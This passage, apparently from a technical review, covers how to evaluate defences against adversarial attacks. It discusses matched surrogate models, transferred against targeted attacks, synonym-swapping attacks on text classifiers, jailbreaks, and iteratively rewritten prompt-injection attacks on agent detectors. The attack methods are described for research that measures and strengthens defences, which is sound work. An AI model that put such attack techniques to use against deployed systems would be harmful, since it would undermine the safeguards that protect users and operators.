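| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 33.2 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | 49.4 | 0.5 | 18.0 | 8.2 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 67.1 | 51.9 | 73.4 | 86.8 |

In the first row, the defended models do better by 69 points with undefended sources but by only 12 with defended ones. In the last row, changing the source changes which models look more robust. The defended networks' error rate is 15 points lower than that of the undefended networks with undefended sources, but 13 points higher with defended ones. Some of that reversal may reflect errors unrelated to the attacks, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat and these totals include such errors.

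None of these figures isolates the effect of a defence. Fenaux and colleagues' defended and undefended models differ in many ways besides adversarial training, and the two targets in the GHOST comparison have different architectures. Matched surrogates would remove these differences.

A static evaluation typically tests the defended model only on attacks generated on an undefended source model. A fair report also needs those attacks' success rate on matched surrogates, because the difference between the two success rates is the defence's effect on old attacks. It should also include the success rate of attacks generated on one defended run and tested on another. Without it, readers can't tell whether the defence removed a weakness or only moved it to where attacks from the undefended source miss it.

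The remaining combination, attacks from a defended source on undefended targets, helps interpret the others. If attacks from defended sources often succeed on defended models but seldom on undefended ones, they exploit something the defended models have in common. If they often succeed on both, they may be stronger attacks.

Filling all four cells takes at least two undefended and two defended models, because no model should be tested on attacks generated on itself. The earlier worked example had five surrogates and three defended models, so an evaluator could fill the second row without more training by generating attacks on each defended model and testing them on the other seven. The evaluator should report results for undefended and defended sources separately, because an average over both would depend on how many attacks came from each.

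An evaluation should also state how many attempts each source model required. If nine attempts in ten succeed on an undefended source and one in ten on a defended source, keeping only the successes would hide this difference. The few attacks that beat the defended source could transfer very well and make the defence look weak, even though they were hard to find.

### Differences in architecture, data and class balance

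Evaluators can't always generate attacks on a model built and trained like the target. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the source and target models differ in architecture, in the origin of their training data, or in class balance (the proportions of the classes in that data). They trained 72 networks, 24 each to tell apart cats and dogs, bicycles and motorbikes, and men and women. Each set of 24 covered every combination of two image search engines, three architectures and four class balances. Within each task, every network was the source for attacks on all 24.

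Attacks worked much better when the source and target models had the same architecture, and many hardly worked when they didn't. An evaluator who screens attacks on several architectures will therefore keep a small, unusual set that can transfer between them. Matched surrogates with the same architecture as the adversarially trained network give a more representative set.

Alecci and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of architecture, data and class balance, so when all three matched, the source and target were the same network. The apparent drop in attack success from a mismatch therefore includes the drop from moving to a new training run. A second network trained with the same combination would have shown how much of the drop came from the new run alone. The comparison between architectures is less affected, because attacks also worked well between networks that shared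 an architecture but differed in data or class balance.

Class balance mattered most when one class made up only 20% of the target's training data. When the classes were men and women, attackers could easily make the target mistake the rarer class for the common one, whatever the balance of the source's data, but the reverse was very difficult. A filter for harmful text often has few harmful examples to learn from, so the attacks that matter most, which make the filter mistake harmful text for harmless text, may be the easy ones. If adversarial training adds harmful examples, it also changes the class balance, so the surrogates need the same number of ordinary harmful examples added to their training data. Evaluations should report attack success rates separately for each class.

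Alecci and colleagues also report that attacks were less effective when the source and target models were trained on images from different search engines, even though both collections showed the same kinds of object and had gone through the same manual checks.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to adversarially trained models. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied it to five detectors of faked faces, with equal class balance throughout. They trained each detector from scratch with and without adversarial examples, and tested every version against attacks generated on the five undefended detectors. The table gives average attack success rates. PGD is projected gradient descent, and "all three attacks" also includes a one-step gradient attack and an attack designed for deepfake detectors.

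| Adversarial training examples | Source with the same architecture, familiar images | Source with another architecture, familiar images | Source with the same architecture, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD, generated on the detector's own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% |
| PGD, generated on several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% |
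| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% |

The 85.7% in the first column comes from undefended detectors that faced attacks generated on themselves. The defended detectors in that column faced the same attacks rather than new ones generated on them. Serrano and colleagues call this the white-box case, but that term means attacks generated with full access to the target, so it fits only the undefended detectors. With PGD examples from several architectures, the apparent gain is 70 points in the first column and 54 in the second, where no detector faced its own attacks. The defended detectors' rates are nearly the same in both columns, so most of the 16-point difference comes from the undefended baseline. Part of that could be due to the change of architecture, and retrained undefended detectors would have separated this from the effect of facing their own attacks.

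The columns also show the benefit of training on attacks from several architectures. Detectors trained on all three attacks on their own architecture failed on 1.1% of attacks from an undefended detector with that architecture, but on 20.1% of attacks from detectors with other architectures. With training examples from several architectures, the rates were 5.2% and 6.2%. The less general defence would have scored better in an evaluation that used only attacks from the detector's own architecture.

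In the last column, the attacked images came from a second collection of deepfakes, while the sources and targets had all trained on the first. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate in all four versions shown, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the patterns in their adversarial examples. But the rate counts every attacked image that a detector misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified anyway. The detectors were much worse at recognising fakes from the second collection even without an attack, so ordinary mistakes may account for much of the 53% to 59%. Reporting the error rate on the same images before the attack would show how much the attack added.

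## What cross-model testing misses and what it costs

Matched surrogates remove the selection effect, but they don't change where the attacks came from. If every attack was developed against undefended models, a defended model may resist them all and still fail on attacks developed directly against it.

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, the defended network was 86 points more accurate than the undefended one under attacks generated on an undefended copy. Selection can't explain this gap, because neither network was the attack source. The gap was only 46 points when each network faced attacks generated on itself.

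### Why transferred attacks give only a bound

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the adversarial risk $r^*(f)$ of a model $f$ as its average loss when the attacker finds the worst permitted change to every input. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, $r^*(f)$ is the share of inputs on which at least one permitted attack would work. Computing it would mean checking every permitted change, so evaluators instead measure $\hat r(f)$, the share of inputs on which their own attacks work.

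A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a search can fail even when an attack exists. With any attack method, measured accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain against a perfect attacker. When evaluators attack the target directly, they can tighten this bound by searching harder. That may not help with transferred attacks, because even a perfect search on the source model finds only that model's weaknesses, and the target may have others.

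Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true and the measured risk the model's *obscurity* to the attack, $o(f)=r^*(f)-\hat r(f)$. For a surrogate $s$ and a defended model $d$, the measured effect of the defence is then

$$\hat r(s)-\hat r(d)=\big[r^*(s)-r^*(d)\big]+\big[o(d)-o(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the true reduction in risk. The second is an error that depends on how much the attacks miss in each model. Surrogates resemble an undefended attack source more closely than defended models do, so the attacks probably miss more of the defended models' weaknesses and the comparison overstates the defence. Training more models or collecting more attacks from the same source narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this error. Because the measured effect is the difference between two bounds, it isn't itself a bound on the true effect.

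Uesato and colleagues single out defences that process an image before passing it to an existing classifier. Evaluators often attack the classifier alone and replay the attacks on the combined system. The combined system may have many weaknesses of its own, but it will look robust if those weaknesses differ enough from the classifier's.

They looked for such weaknesses with an adaptive attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. The attack adds a random pattern of small changes to all the pixels, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two losses. Averaging over many patterns estimates the direction that raises the loss, even if the defence hides or distorts the gradients. They combined this attack with gradient-based ones and tested five defences, limiting the change to each pixel to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR10 and 2 out of 255 on ImageNet.

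| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR10 | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR10 | 47% | below 47% |
| Processing that blocks gradients | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random processing | ImageNet | 36% | below 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

Only adversarial training kept most of its measured robustness. The 47% is close to the 46.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured by attacking their defended network directly, so a better attack had less weakness left to uncover. Uesato and colleagues also describe a model whose accuracy hardly changed under a transferred attack but fell to 0% under stronger ones.

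They advise evaluators to ask whether a test would find adversarial inputs if the model had any. For an adaptive attack, this means working out which part of the defence makes the usual attack fail and choosing a method that doesn't depend on that part. Attacks collected before the defence existed can't be tailored to it in this way, whichever baseline is used.

### Text classifiers retrained with new seeds

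Si and colleagues compared static and targeted evaluation in 2020, using BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than today's language models. They fine-tuned each to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and attacked it with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms. They then fine-tuned each model twice more, changing only the seed, and tested these matched surrogates on the old attacks and on new ones. The table gives accuracy under attack.

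| Model | Full reviews, old attacks | Full reviews, new attacks | Single sentences, old attacks | Single sentences, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| BERT, second seed | 76.6% | 1.6% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| BERT, third seed | 76.2% | 2.5% | 45.8% | 3.0% |
| Original RoBERTa | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| RoBERTa, second seed | 77.5% | 3.5% | 41.6% | 5.8% |
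| RoBERTa, third seed | 76.6% | 2.9% | 40.9% | 9.3% |

On full reviews, retraining with a new seed raised accuracy on the old attacks by 73 to 76 points without any defence. New attacks on the retrained models lowered their accuracy to about the same level as that of the originals. The selection effect is much larger here than for Chang and colleagues' ready-made jailbreaks, probably because TextFooler adjusts each attack to one model and can stop as soon as that model's predicted label changes.

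Si and colleagues also tested adversarial data augmentation. Under new TextFooler attacks, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy only from 6.4% to 12.5% on full reviews, but from 25.5% to 44.6% on a collection of news articles. They state that the augmented models did well on old attacks but poorly on new ones. They conclude that the method is ineffective against targeted attacks, which is too strong given the gain on news articles.

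Targeted evaluation still has to account for differences between training runs. PWWS, another synonym-swapping program, reduced the accuracy of the three undefended RoBERTa models on full reviews to 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. The undefended RoBERTa in the augmentation experiment, evidently a separate run, reached 28.1%, and the augmented model reached 24.8%. Augmentation looks like a gain of nearly 9 points against the first baseline and a loss of about 3 points against the last. The four undefended models average 22.2%, but they vary so much that any real effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

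### Training on a fixed set of attacks

A defence can also make a model easier to attack directly. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could alter six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours. Rivas and Frank compared two kinds of adversarial training. In the first, they trained on the ordinary records plus ten attacked copies of the data, generated on a frozen undefended model. In the second, they generated attacks against the current model throughout training.

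They then attacked each finished model directly. Their attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turned into errors. The table gives the rates for the largest changes they tested, up to 0.3 standard deviations per field.

| Training | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| With attacks generated on a frozen model | 46.8% | 93.6% |
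| With attacks generated on the current model | 2.4% | 3.3% |

Training on the frozen model's attacks made the neural network about five times as vulnerable as the undefended network. The added vulnerability did not show on unaltered records, where the trained network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on high and low earners, was 78.6%, against 78.3% for the undefended network. Under attack, its balanced accuracy fell to 4.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

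An accuracy this low suggests that the network had learned to recognise the frozen model's attacks. Those attacks make high earners look more like low earners, and low earners more like high earners. A network trained on enough of them may learn to treat this shift as evidence of the opposite label, and a new attack could then exploit that rule. If this is right, replaying the frozen model's attacks would have made the defence look very effective.

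Rivas and Frank kept only average results for training on the frozen model's attacks, so that comparison has no confidence interval. For the other two kinds of training, they report three pairs of networks, each pair with its own seed and data split. In this targeted evaluation with a fair, retrained baseline, training on current attacks lowered the neural network's attack success rate by 15.7, 15.4 and 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the average, calculated from these differences, is 14.4 to 16.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

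### Old and new attacks on an agent

Training on fixed attacks doesn't always backfire. Liu and colleagues trained their detector of malicious instructions on paraphrases that a language model had written in advance, without optimising them against any detector. They trained other versions on perturbed numerical inputs instead, recalculating the perturbation for every batch as the detector changed. The two methods gave nearly the same trade-off between usefulness and attack success. Because the paraphrases weren't fitted to one model, they contained no model-specific pattern for the detector to learn.

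Liu and colleagues tested these detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with shorter tasks than AgentDyn. The static attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo. For the new attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, with feedback after each attempt on whether it had worked on the defended agent. Liu and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but the attacker gets only this feedback and no information about how the detector works, so the test is closer to an ordinary targeted evaluation.

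| Weight of paraphrased attacks in training | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of the static attack | Success of new attacks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% (±1.7) |
| 0.001 | 58.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% (±0.6) |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% (±0.5) |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first row averages four training seeds and the others three. A static evaluation would show no benefit from adversarial training, because the detector already stopped the standard attack without it. But raising the adversarial training weight from 0.001, which is almost none, to 0.01 halves the success rate of new attacks. Static evaluation can therefore understate a defence as well as overstate it, and retrained surrogates don't help when the attacks are too weak to succeed on them.

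The last row also shows why attack success rates should be reported with a measure of usefulness. A detector can stop attacks by deleting most of what an agent reads, but this also stops the agent from doing ordinary work. At a weight of 0.05, no new attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the agent's task completion rate was 16 percentage points lower than with the unchanged detector. On AgentDyn, the agent completed only 3.3% of tasks at the same weight.

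### Equal effort and suitable attacks

Targeted evaluation avoids selection on the original because each model is tested with attacks generated against it. But the comparison is fair only if the attacker tries equally hard on every model and uses a method that suits each one.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, new attacks were sometimes weaker than old ones. On an agent without any defence, the static attack succeeded 59.6% of the time and the new attacks 52.5%. Against Segment, a defence that tries to remove malicious passages, the static attack succeeded 53.8% of the time and the new attacks 22.9%. Against PIGuard, a detector, the static attack never succeeded, but the new attacks did 26.7% of the time. An evaluator who used only new attacks would rank Segment slightly above PIGuard, even though an attacker could beat Segment more than half the time by pasting in the static attack's standard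 text.

Each model's true risk is at least as high as the larger of its two failure rates. Evaluators can get a tighter lower bound by counting an item as a failure if either kind of attack works on it. They should apply this rule to both surrogates and defended models, but leave out the original model because the old attacks were selected for succeeding against it.

An attack that works well on undefended models may be poorly suited to defended ones. Rivas and Frank tried a one-step and a ten-step attack on their undefended neural networks, and both succeeded about 18.6% of the time. This suggests that the ten-step attack misses little on those networks, but it doesn't show that the attack is strong enough for the defended ones. Testing a few defended models with a stronger or differently designed attack would be a useful check.

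Unequal attack effort can make identical models appear to differ. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, for example, 100 attempts per item will break about 87% of the items, but 20 will break only about 33%. Evaluators should hold the number of attempts or the attackers' working time equal across models, and report success rates at several levels of effort.

A success rate alone also doesn't show how much of the text the attacker had to change. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS attacks on full reviews only from 24.2% to 25.8%, but the share of words that the program had to replace rose from 24% to 35%. The defence might have shown a larger benefit if replacements had been limited. For the augmented RoBERTa, the program replaced 49% of the words, and a review that has changed this much may no longer express the same opinion. Some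 attacks may therefore have been counted as successes only because the review kept a label that no longer fit.

Static evaluation with matched surrogates measures how much the defence reduces the success of existing attacks. This matters when attackers copy prompts from public collections, or when developers want to know whether a patch has fixed a known weakness. Targeted evaluation measures how often an attacker with a given budget and kind of access can find a new attack that works. A defence might block most copied prompts but barely slow down a skilled attacker, so developers who expect both kinds of attacker need both results.

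### Counting runs and tests

Static and targeted evaluation both need $K$ undefended surrogates and $L$ defended models, because chance differences between training runs affect either result. If training one surrogate takes $c_u$ compute and training one defended model takes $c_d$, training them all takes $Kc_u+Lc_d$. Static evaluation also needs one attack search on the original model, while targeted evaluation needs a search on each of the $K+L$ models. Testing $n$ attacks on every model, with $m$ sampled answers per attack, produces $(K+L)nm$ answers for a judge to label.

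In the earlier example of five surrogates, three defended models and 500 attacks, collecting 20 answers per attack from each model would produce 80,000 answers. That is far fewer than in the study by Chang and colleagues, where 150 models gave about 9.6 million answers to the jailbreak prompts alone. Generating another 500 attacks on each defended model, and testing each set on the other seven models, would raise the total to 290,000.

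When people write the attacks, finding them usually takes far longer than testing them on other models. At the speeds that Ziegler and colleagues measured with their word-suggestion tool, finding 500 attacks on the original model would take about 108 hours. Finding 500 new attacks on each of the five surrogates and three defended models would take about 1,190 hours.

Surrogates often account for a small part of the training compute. In adversarial training with a seven-step attack, each update takes eight gradient calculations instead of one, so a defended run takes roughly eight times as much compute as an undefended run of the same length. Three defended models then take as much compute as 24 undefended runs, and five undefended surrogates add about a fifth to that. When developers just add stored attacks to the training data, defended and undefended runs take about the same compute, not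 counting the work of collecting the attacks.

Pretraining takes far more computation. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten language models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, each pretrained from scratch on 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and differing only in the seed for the initial weights. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 6.7 billion parameters needs about $8.4\times10^{21}$ calculations. One A100, a processor widely used for such work at the time, would need roughly 15,000 hours to train each model if it ran at half its peak speed. This is an estimate, and the true figure depends on how efficiently the processors work together.

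At that rate, pretraining five surrogates and three defended models separately would take 120,000 A100-hours, or nearly 14 years on one processor. Commercial developers train on far more than 210 billion tokens, so they would need even more computing time.

### Cheaper designs

Evaluators can avoid most of this cost, but each way of doing so limits what they can conclude.

| Design | New training needed | Remaining bias or uncertainty |
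|---|---|---|
| Repeat only post-training | $K+L$ post-training runs | No bias if all models share a base; otherwise the defence gets credit for differences between bases |
| Use a public suite of models | Mainly the defended models | Results may not carry over to the developer's own model |
| Test at small scale | All runs, but much cheaper | Large models may respond differently to the attacks and the defence |
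| Make new attacks on the original and defended models | None | Chance differences between two runs, and unequal attack effort |
| Replay every candidate attack, including those that failed | None | Chance differences between two runs; biased if attackers adjusted candidates to the original |

When the original and defended models share a base, the obvious choice is to repeat only post-training. By the same rule, post-training a model of this size on a billion tokens would take about 70 A100-hours, and eight runs under 600 instead of 120,000. These surrogates also keep the weaknesses that the original inherited from pretraining.

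The resulting confidence interval applies only to that base. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in how often their models broke to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. An evaluator who varies only the seed captures 19 of the 51 percentage points of variation between models with the same recipe, so an interval for new pretraining runs would have to be about 1.6 times as wide. This factor is rough, because the 95% interval for the base model's share runs from 16% to 59%.

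Public suites of already trained models, such as DataDecide, provide some of that missing variation. Each of DataDecide's one-billion-parameter models was trained on 100 billion tokens, so pretraining one would take about 1,100 A100-hours by the same estimate. Chang and colleagues have also released their post-trained models and the judge's labels for each prompt. An evaluator could pick one of these models as the original, collect attacks on it and use others as surrogates, so that only the defended models need training.

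With a single recipe, this gives only three pairs of surrogate and defended models with separate bases, so the interval would be wide. Several recipes would narrow it and show whether the defence works on models with different training data. But the evaluator has to run the whole comparison within the suite. The released models can't serve as matched surrogates for a developer's own chatbot, because its recipe is different, and they are of little use for evaluating a defence that works only in larger models.

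Using smaller models reduces the compute further. If training tokens are scaled down in proportion to parameters, pretraining a model with 150 million parameters takes about a fortieth of the compute needed for one with a billion. Since a new pretraining run reduces agreement on jailbreaks by similar amounts at both sizes, small models can help an evaluator judge whether selection will probably add a few points or several dozen for a given attack method. They are less useful for measuring the defence, because the smallest ones seldom refuse jailbreaks.

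Evaluators who can't train models can run new attacks on both the original and defended models with equal effort. This removes the selection effect, but the four undefended RoBERTa models show that one run can differ from another by 12 points under new attacks, so a small difference between one original and one defended model is weak evidence that the defence works. A high attack success rate on the defended model shows that it is vulnerable, even without a baseline.

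Keeping the failed attempts takes almost no effort. If developers replay every attempt on the defended model, the original model is a fair baseline because nobody has discarded the attacks it resisted, although it is still only one training run. Developers who saved only the successful attacks can't make this comparison later. If the attackers revised each prompt in response to the original model's answers, even a complete record would bias the comparison in the defended model's favour, and the evaluator would still need surrogates or new attacks.
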